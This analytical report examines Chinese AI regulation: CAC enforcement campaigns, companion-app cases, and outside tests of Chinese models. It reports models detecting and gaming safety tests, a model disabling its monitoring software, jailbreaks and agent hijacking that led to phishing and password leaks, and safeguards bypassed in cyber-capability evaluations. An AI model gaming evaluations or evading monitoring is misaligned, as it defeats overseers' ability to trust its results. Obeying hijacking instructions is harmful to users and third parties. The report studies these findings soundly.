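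Officials ordered the smaller Sichuan company's mini-program offline. It offered AI chat and image generation inside WeChat and had neither visible nor hidden labels. No report mentions a suspension of the ByteDance products. Two cases are too few to establish that officials favour large companies, and these two differed in other ways. The Sichuan company had also skipped its security assessment, and closing a mini-program disrupts far fewer people than closing a leading video editor.

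Four agencies signed the labelling measures, and any of them could have acted. The reports mention only the CAC and its local offices, not MIIT, the police or the broadcasting regulator, so ByteDance faced one investigation rather than four.

### How a newspaper got a companion app removed

The EchoMe case began in late April and early May 2026, when reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, tested several AI companion apps, including EchoMe and Zhumengdao. They found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap, the apps did not clearly label AI content, and characters made sexual remarks. Some apps charged users to unlock intimate storylines.

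Southern Metropolis Daily's follow-up, *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), describes the official response. On 28 May the cyberspace office of Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where EchoMe's company is based, said it had seen the newspaper's earlier report and had the app withdrawn for correction. EchoMe's manager promised that a new version would send users under 18 to a youth mode and check adults' real names. The app was still missing from stores on 21 July.

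Zhumengdao stayed available and added an age check. The Shanghai cyberspace office said in June that it would give local companion services more guidance, and in mid-July it told the newspaper that it had passed the matter to its AI staff. In *AI伴侣乱象调查续*, 彭 (2026) retested a third app, Miaowu Phone, on the day the companion rule took effect and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

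Regulators treated these apps very differently for similar problems, probably in part because the responsible office depends on where a company is based. EchoMe's case shows that a district office, near the bottom of the hierarchy, can take a product off the market without a long procedure or another ministry's help.

But officials acted only after reporters had tested the apps, which regulators could easily have done themselves. A month after the companion rule took effect, a pupil in her last year of middle school said in 新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) that she used three adult accounts and one for minors. The adult accounts mostly offered her romantic storylines and set no time limit. Journalists can find this kind of failure by testing an app, but no one outside a lab could have tested an unreleased model and found that it was disabling its monitoring software.

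### The campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC has run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI, both called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). The first began in April 2025 and was to last three months, according to SLW's *China Launches Special Campaign*. Its first phase focused on illegal applications and labelling, and its second on rumours, pornography and other harmful uses. In Shanghai, officials looked for violations including unregistered AI services, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and tools that undress people in photographs.

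The second campaign began on 30 April 2026, two days after the ByteDance announcement, and was to last four months. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade "digital swill" among its targets. The CAC also planned to examine whether large models had registered and how companies reviewed their safety. It published these totals:

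| Campaign phase | AI products, websites or apps | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| First phase, 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The 2025 totals come from Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. The other figures come from the CAC's own notices, published by 新华网 as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The CAC counted more than 6 million items in the first phase alone, so some news reports are wrong to give 5.61 million as the total for the whole 2026 campaign.

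The product totals include "agents", which on many platforms are chat characters that users build in a few minutes, so they are not counts of companies. At the end of June 2026, China had 1,586 registered services and listed applications combined, so most of the 14,000 products must have been something else. Removing a thousand obscene characters from one platform would add a thousand to the total without affecting the model that runs them all.

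Local offices also seem to count differently. On 12 June 2025, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents in Shanghai's results. Eight days later, the CAC published national totals of 960,000 items and 3,500 products. If the counts were comparable, Shanghai would have supplied about 85% of the content and 77% of the products. Platforms in Zhejiang reported intercepting 25.5 million items and queries, which clearly weren't included in the national total.

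The fall from 14,000 products to 2,400 in 2026 probably reflects a change of target. In the first phase, officials looked for unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. They removed nine open-source datasets, one of the few measures that affected the materials used to build models. In the second phase, they turned to what people did with AI, such as faking disaster footage or impersonating celebrities, and the number of penalised accounts nearly doubled.

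Enforcement continued between the campaigns. In February, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported that, besides the November 2025 actions, the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts over unlabelled AI content. By early May 2026 the number had passed 98,000, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). In July the CAC started another four-month campaign, this one to protect minors online, which included AI characters.

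This record only partly fits Zhang's theory of regulatory cycles. The CAC works in bursts, but the gaps between them have been short, and other agencies haven't rushed to join it the way they did in the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022. Missing labels have also turned up repeatedly, in November, February, April and September. Either the penalties are too light to deter companies, or new AI products appear faster than officials can check them.

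The most lasting effect may be on app stores. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei began checking whether generative AI apps had registered and applied labels before listing them. Apple has since added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). App stores can check every new app year-round, which no cyberspace office has the staff to do, but they can check only the paperwork.

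### Severe risks and the other ministries

No penalty against a frontier lab over a severe risk turned up in searches for the CAC's labelling penalties, campaigns and fines, or in searches for cases about unregistered models, Shanghai companies and companion apps. However, no search specifically targeted severe risks. The searches also didn't cover penalties by MIIT, the science ministry or the police, so it is unclear whether any of the three has sanctioned a frontier lab under AI rules.

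The absence of such a penalty is unsurprising, because officials would have trouble punishing a lab for skipping a test that no rule requires, and the ethics measures have been in force for less than a year.

In its July 2026 notice, the CAC mentioned cyber misuse only to praise companies' precautions against it. It commended MiniMax for blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its models, and DeepSeek for screening its training data for malicious samples. It also named Alibaba and Z.ai as cooperative companies. Officials are evidently interested in whether labs take such precautions, but the notice doesn't indicate whether anyone tested them or what would happen to a lab that did less.

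The May 2025 privacy case is the clearest action against frontier labs by a body outside the CAC. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that the National Cybersecurity Information Center, which is part of the police system, named the two chatbots among apps that collected more personal data than users had authorised or their services needed. The centre applied general rules on personal data that also cover other kinds of apps, such as shopping apps.

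The police appear mostly in cases about users. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes how, in March 2025, after a false story spread that a celebrity had gambled away more than a billion yuan in Macau, the police ministry's cyber bureau traced it to a user who had written it with an AI tool. Alien Chat is an exception, because its developers faced criminal charges for what their app produced. The case suggests that the heaviest penalties for an AI developer come from ordinary criminal law, at least where the product breaks an old and well-understood prohibition.

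### Pressure that leaves no record

Published cases are probably a small part of what officials do. *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law-firm article (朱 and 吕, 2026), describes a company that added a registered model to its own product and assumed that it needed no approval. During an inspection, the local cyberspace office told the company to complete the procedure and correct its product. The article names neither the company nor the office, and mentions no penalty. Many other companies may have received similar instructions.

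During the 2026 campaign, some local offices dealt with companies individually. The Zhejiang office gave major platforms compliance consultations, and the Guangdong office pressed companies to fix particular apps. This could be more effective than a warning, since an official who spends a day with a company's engineers can explain exactly what is wrong. It also lets an official overlook a serious problem at a valued local company without anyone else knowing.

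Even reports of the same event differ over how much pressure officials applied. In its September 2026 notice, the CAC wrote that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their checks on training material and output. According to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), officials had pressed the companies to inspect themselves and improve how they block content harmful to minors. The newspaper may have known more than the CAC published, or it may have made polite wording sound tougher.

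The CAC is also selective about what it publishes. It masks the names of most accounts and small companies but named ByteDance's products in full, presumably because a famous example frightens more people. When Shanghai's office released figures on its part in a national campaign, MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called them "a rare glimpse" of enforcement. The CAC wrote in September that platforms that refused to remove sexual content from their agents could face fines or closure, but it gave no amounts and didn't say which platform got which penalty.

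Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure. Doubao and Qwen shut down their user-built characters on the day the companion rule took effect, which left officials little to penalise. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that platforms had too many characters to check individually, so they closed the whole feature to be safe. In a July 2026 China Newsweek article on the shutdowns, a user said that a character she had built became noticeably colder in April and began refusing to hug her. She guessed that the company had already started adjusting its product.

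A count of penalties can therefore make compliance look better or worse than it is. Few penalties might mean that companies obey, that officials settle cases quietly, or that nobody is checking. The repeated cases and the newspaper tests show that not all companies comply with the rules on labels and sexual content. There is no similar evidence of what labs would do if officials started asking about severe risks.

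### One agency in the lead, or several

Most known penalties under AI rules come from the CAC, although other agencies also signed every rule it has enforced. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that the 2026 campaign also involved the police and other agencies, but in its notices the CAC credits its own offices and the platforms with the results. Guangdong's cyberspace office set up a mechanism to coordinate several local departments. No published case against an AI provider shows two agencies acting on the same conduct.

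The closest example concerns customers in Shanghai, where the police work with the market regulator, the commerce commission and the cyberspace office against people who use AI to make false claims against online sellers. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026) also describes a joint opinion on professional claimants that the market regulator and seven other bodies, including the city's high court, issued in October 2025. Everyone involved wants the same result, and the sellers have good reason to complain.

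Personal data offers a better comparison because three agencies openly share the work. In April 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry began a joint campaign against apps that misuse personal information. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that by 19 August they and other authorities had penalised more than 400 apps and software components, publicly named over 1,100 and told more than 4,000 to make corrections. In September they named another 82 apps, which ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms* (2026) groups by violation. Regulators have named far fewer companies in the AI campaigns.

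Shared authority evidently doesn't prevent vigorous enforcement, though it may not cause it either. The privacy agencies can rely on a law with heavy fines, there are far more ordinary apps than AI services, and the agencies' tests are easier. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, which examined the 82 apps, could check whether an app had a privacy notice or a box ticked in advance. Measuring whether a model will help with a cyberattack takes much more skill.

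The case of Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan suggests that a second agency is useful when it checks for different problems than the first. The CAC's officials had presumably examined both chatbots at registration. The police-linked centre later checked the apps in Tencent's store for something the registration tests barely cover, and found violations that officials would probably have missed by rereading the registration file.

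## What the labs test and publish

Chinese regulators don't publish the scores that models get at registration, so most public evidence about how the models behave comes from outside tests. These tests suggest that labs have trained their models to avoid forbidden political content, at least in Chinese. Protection against dangerous requests varies much more between labs, and even the better-protected models have large gaps.

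### Refusals and altered answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

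An error like that could come from gaps in the training data as well as from deliberate training. Censors had removed much of the material on banned subjects from the Chinese web before any lab collected it, so the data may contain very little about them.

Testing one model in several languages helps separate the two explanations. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking this way. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese answers therefore seem to have left out information the model had learned, although what a model learns in one language doesn't always carry over to another.

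CAISI is not neutral. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But it also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did, which fits Pan and Xu's results.

### Requests for dangerous help

The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

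Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 clearly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests, even with the most effective jailbreak. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, though far more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the biology answers were detailed, but not whether they were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

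Whether GLM-5.2 refused a task depended on how testers presented it. It refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws with no openly malicious purpose. Helping with such tasks can be appropriate, because security teams write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. A lab that controls access to its model can limit this help to customers it has vetted, but once a lab publishes the weights, it can't tell whether the people using them are defenders or attackers.

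The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found a similar weakness in Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. The damage it could do was instead limited by its ability. In a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, it reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts, while the best American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

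That limit is moving quickly. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an American model from February. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Japan's AI safety institute found that the new model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

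GLM-5.3's safeguards lagged behind its cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The paper was published through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the exact rates need independent confirmation. The claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable has broader support, because CAISI's September assessment also ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

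### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

| Model | Political content | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | The most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025 | Responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit tasks |
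| Kimi K3 | Not reported | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at exploits or simulated attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Not reported | Simple techniques bypassed safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests |

R1-0528 is the only model in the table with results for both censorship and misuse. It was heavily censored in Chinese and easy to misuse, as one would expect if its developer had worked mainly on the tests required for registration.

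But the two results aren't directly comparable, because CAISI used a jailbreak for the malicious requests and asked the political questions without one. If the same jailbreak also produced a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, DeepSeek's political training would be just as fragile as its safety training, and the apparent difference would come from the test method. Running the same set of jailbreaks on both kinds of question would settle this with little effort.

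GLM-5.2 is also a sign that Chinese labs care about more than politics. Z.ai evidently trained the model to refuse hacking requests, though nothing in the registration standard specifically requires this. The model refused such requests when they sounded criminal but not when they sounded like part of someone's job.

Some of these scores may overstate how safe the models are. In June 2026, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was testing them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the test scenario was probably fictional. A model that refuses because it recognises a test may behave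 differently with a real criminal. A model might also help with an attack because it believes the attack is imaginary.

China also has its own monitor, a platform that Concordia AI launched in 2025 to track models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first Chinese platform devoted to catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, the last of which the American evaluations above leave out. Its great advantage is that it repeats its measurements, because a one-off evaluation can't show whether a lab's safeguards are improving as fast as its models. But Concordia has no official power, so a bad score doesn't affect a lab unless customers or regulators act on it.

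### Hosted services and downloadable weights

Chinese developers train their models to be cautious and also run filters alongside them on their own servers. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes a keyword filter that the security company Qihoo 360 showed at a launch event. Foreign researchers can study Chinese models in a less censored form by downloading the weights, which don't include these filters.

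In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and rated the model's safety much higher with the company's risk-control system added. DeepSeek also acknowledged that people could jailbreak the model or weaken its protections by retraining it. By DeepSeek's account, R1 is therefore less safe when a company runs it on its own machines than when someone uses it through DeepSeek's app.

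For its safeguards tests, CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The gap between the two countries' models therefore reflects both how each lab trained its model and whether the lab kept the model on its own servers.

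Keeping a model on a company's servers doesn't guarantee protection either. The Kimi K3 results came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's target date for publishing the weights, so the British and American testers were probably using a hosted version. That version's safeguards did not stop the attempted attacks.

Z.ai said it had safeguarded GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the training is built into the weights, so a criminal could run the model without the screening or monitoring.

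Political training is no harder to remove. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided and published the result as R1 1776. A Chinese regulator concerned with what people read inside China can tolerate this, because a company that offers such a model to the Chinese public has to register it. Registration does not protect against an attacker who runs a retrained model privately.

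### A count of 857 releases

The labs themselves publish little about safety. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The table's figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

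| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result tied to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows come from subtracting the published totals. One example of late publication is DeepSeek's safety results for R1, which appeared in a *Nature* paper eight months after the model.

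Labs still tested some of the 813 releases that had no disclosure. They submit confidential test results when they register a chatbot, so officials have probably seen scores for many of the models that SemiAnalysis found undocumented. In July 2026 the CAC also praised DeepSeek and MiniMax for precautions against cyber misuse, so labs do at least some safety work that outsiders can't examine.

Those files are weaker evidence that labs test for severe risks, because registration doesn't require such tests. A lab that publishes nothing about whether its models can help people make weapons may have found alarming results and withheld them, tested and found nothing alarming, or never tested.

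The 3.6% figure also gives every release equal weight. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, and a version small enough for a phone matters far less than the flagship. The count begins in 2021, so it includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results. A more informative figure would be the share of labs whose most capable model in 2026 had safety results at launch, which could be higher or lower than 3.6%.

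Labs are much keener to publish evidence of ability than evidence of safety. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), which chose its benchmarks in advance, found V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the American frontier. Z.ai published no cyber or safeguards results for GLM-5.2, but its model card for the next version, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists a score for developing exploits among its software benchmarks. That score indicates how dangerous the model could be if used for hacking, but doesn't measure how often it refuses to help.

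### What labs have promised

The most demanding promises any Chinese lab has made are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge that Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

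Few companies worldwide had such a framework at first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 that published or updated one in 2025. At the end of that year, the American evaluator METR also listed 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Z.ai and MiniMax had therefore missed the deadline by at least ten months. They faced no penalty because the Seoul commitments have no enforcement body.

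The domestic commitments are less demanding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the industry ministry's CAICT. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models through red-teaming (simulated attacks), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul text, the commitments didn't require companies to name a level of danger at which they would stop.

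No independent body verifies these commitments, and the alliance that collects them represents the companies' own industry. Outsiders can check the promise of openness most easily, and the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that companies have kept it poorly. Red-teaming is harder to judge from outside, though GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks suggests that Z.ai tested the model against them.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is closer to the Seoul design. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. A model below the yellow line can be released with ordinary precautions, one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and restricted use, and crossing a red line should halt development or deployment. The framework covers misuse for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons,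 as well as loss of control.

The laboratory then applied the lines to leading Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone. A year later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, so the cyberattack results from mid-2025 are weak evidence about the models that people can download now.

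The framework gives Chinese labs ready-made thresholds in their own language, but they are free to ignore it. Unlike TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, it does not have a regulator's backing.

The clearest change in a lab's behaviour by late 2026 was Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said on launch day that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. A governance researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds.

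The delay set a precedent, but its result was disappointing. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, and within another month Anthropic's researchers were bypassing the safeguards. It is unclear whether Z.ai had decided beforehand what finding would make it wait longer or withhold the weights entirely. Without such a threshold, a delay mostly gives defenders time to prepare.

### Why a lab might comply

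A lab may follow a safety demand to get registered, keep foreign users, satisfy investors or protect its reputation, or because its researchers believe in it. These motives often lead a lab to do the same thing. They are easiest to tell apart when only one of them changes.

Registration explains political refusals well. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English, although the same investors and researchers were behind it in both languages. Foreign users have no reason to want party talking points, and some would pay to avoid them. The main alternative explanation is that the model's answers reflect censored Chinese text in its training data. ByteDance runs separate chatbots for China and other countries, so comparing them could help test this. If the foreign one answered political questions freely in Chinese, training data would be a poor explanation for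 the domestic one's refusals.

Registration is a poor explanation for the labs' hacking safeguards. Two Beijing companies released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within two months of one another. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks it was given, but the testers used different tasks, so the models' refusals are hard to rank. Only Z.ai delayed releasing its weights for safety reasons. Both companies faced the same number of agencies and the same rules, so these can't account for that difference.

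Investors are a possible cause, because Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, while Moonshot was still private, and a listed company has more to lose from a scandal. But being listed was not enough, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 five months later without any safeguards results. By mid-July Z.ai had more at stake. Its market value had grown from $7 billion to about $65 billion, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai, for which it would need official goodwill.

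Investor pressure and state pressure are also hard to tell apart in China. Cheng and Lim (2025) find in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that the state typically holds minority stakes in AI companies and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while founders run the business. Local governments mostly use money to win companies' cooperation. A director who asks for caution or a faster launch may therefore be speaking for shareholders, a city government or both.

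Between Z.ai's two releases, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts. CAISI's critical assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated the next day. Z.ai's new model was also far better at hacking. Z.ai might have delayed releasing the weights to discourage new restrictions, to answer foreign critics, or because its own test results worried its staff. The dates are consistent with all three explanations.

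The announcement could also have helped Z.ai's reputation more simply, because saying that a model is too good at hacking to release at once advertises the model's ability. News coverage compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models. Z.ai gave up little by waiting, since its two-week delay was only slightly longer than a rival's ordinary schedule. Moonshot had planned a gap of up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A delay of several months, or a decision to keep a profitable model closed, would be much stronger evidence of concern about safety.

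Foreign users give labs a reason to care about security apart from Chinese regulation. Stanford HAI describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Companies that build products on these models want agents that outsiders can't hijack, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. These companies have less reason to demand that a model refuse to help with a pathogen, because the victims would probably be other people. If foreign demand drives safety work, protection against hijacking should improve faster than protection against misuse. GLM-5.2 fits that pattern, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

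Researchers' convictions are the hardest motive to observe. The best evidence of them would be a lab publishing damaging results that nobody had asked for. DeepSeek's frank account of R1's weaknesses comes close, but peer reviewers at *Nature* had asked for more detail on safety. This suggests that peer review can push Chinese labs to disclose more, since their scientists want to publish in leading journals and a journal can refuse a paper that leaves out safety tests.

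DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of whether investors push labs to publish safety results. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent. Until then, its founder's hedge fund had paid for most of its work. If DeepSeek starts to publish safety results at launch while labs with unchanged ownership do not, investor pressure would be a plausible cause. If all the labs start at once, a new rule or an unpublished instruction from regulators would be more likely.

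## Studies of environmental regulation

Chinese pollution control comes closest to an experiment on the effects of overlapping regulators, since no one can rerun the past few years of Chinese AI policy with a single regulator in charge. Many agencies have shared responsibility for pollution control for decades, instruments measure pollution in rivers and air, and the government has changed its institutions at known dates, sometimes in only part of the country at first.

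Water policy is the usual example of this division, which a Chinese saying describes as nine dragons managing the water. Under the old arrangement, the water ministry ran rivers and reservoirs, the environment agency regulated factories, the construction ministry oversaw city sewage and the agriculture ministry dealt with farm run-off. Each could therefore fairly blame the other three when a lake filled with algae.

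### Regulators who worked for the polluters

In the first issue of the *China Environment Series* (1997), Kenneth Lieberthal, one of the two scholars behind the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, asked why China's environmental laws had little effect on pollution. The laws were impressive, and the country had environmental offices from Beijing down to the townships.

Lieberthal argued that local environmental offices worked for the governments they were supposed to police. Each office had two superiors, and the local government was much the more powerful one. Local leaders won promotion by delivering economic growth. Township leaders often ran the factories as well, appointing the managers, arranging credit and keeping the profits.

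In some documented cases, a local environmental office fined a large factory and passed the money to the local government, which gave the factory a tax break of about the same size. The factory lost almost nothing, even though both offices had done their jobs. After China began charging for excessive discharges into rivers, offending factories also moved noticeably towards the downstream edges of townships and counties, where most of their waste would flow into neighbouring areas.

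Lieberthal argued that Beijing could still get its way if the top leaders all agreed on an issue and gave it priority, and if they could measure whether lower levels of government complied. Birth control met these conditions, but most environmental policies did not. Later researchers have mainly tested what happens when the government measures compliance better or gives an issue higher priority.

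Van Rooij (2006), in *Regulating Land and Pollution in China*, took a more sympathetic view of lenient officials, based on fieldwork around Lake Dianchi, beside the southwestern city of Kunming. Small restaurants, for example, often couldn't afford the smoke filters that the law required. The minimum fine for not having them was 10,000 yuan, about what it cost to open such a restaurant. Many villagers also depended on polluting factories for work. Van Rooij doubted that moving power to higher levels of government would be enough, because the law would still conflict with people's livelihoods.

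Kunming also had overlapping authorities. In one case, the bureau that managed the lake accused a company of three sewage violations. The company replied that another government department had told it to replace the pipes. The bureau's agent dropped two of the accusations, one of them because the company was following the city government's orders, and fined the company the legal minimum of 5,000 yuan for the third violation. This single case shows how a company can use one authority's instructions as a defence against another.

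### Rivers and the edges of responsibility

From 2006, the central government tried to change local leaders' incentives by making pollution targets a hard criterion for promotion, according to *Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, used this change to study rivers at provincial borders, where leaders had the least reason to prevent pollution because people downstream would suffer most of the harm. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that researchers have found the same problem in the European Union, in southern Brazil and along the border between the United States and Canada.

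The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in pollution at the borders with the change elsewhere over the same period, which removes any trend common to both. Pollution at the borders improved on the measures that Beijing had targeted, but not on heavy metals, which it had not targeted.

The improvement happened without merging agencies or giving any province authority over its neighbour. But provincial leaders share a superior who decides their careers. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders: When Does Free Riding Cease?* (2013). This evidence suggests that free-riding among authorities of equal rank can shrink when their superior rewards each of them for a result it can measure.

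Heavy metals can be worse for people than the pollution that officials cleaned up. The water targets centred on chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste in a water sample. Chen, Kahn and colleagues point out that this gave local officials little reason to spend money on petroleum, lead, mercury or phenol, all of which do more harm. They also found that stricter regulation in some places than others pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste did more damage as it flowed down.

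Mercury pollution didn't fall, but that doesn't mean it rose. Officials may have neglected mercury just as much before 2006, in which case the targets did some good without directly harming control of other pollutants. It would be more worrying if officials had moved inspectors and money from metals to COD. The border result alone can't show which happened.

A second study, *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang 2020), shows how precisely officials targeted their efforts. It compares factories just upstream and just downstream of river monitoring stations, a method called spatial regression discontinuity. A station detects waste only from upstream factories, so only those factories can hurt a local leader's evaluation. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have been alike, which is plausible because the government placed its stations to cover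 major rivers, lakes and reservoirs.

Factories just upstream of monitoring stations emitted 57% less pollution and were 24% less productive than those just downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*. Most of the lost productivity came from spending on equipment to reduce pollution. The productivity gap did not appear until 2003, when the government announced new targets, and the stricter regulation applied only within a few kilometres of the stations.

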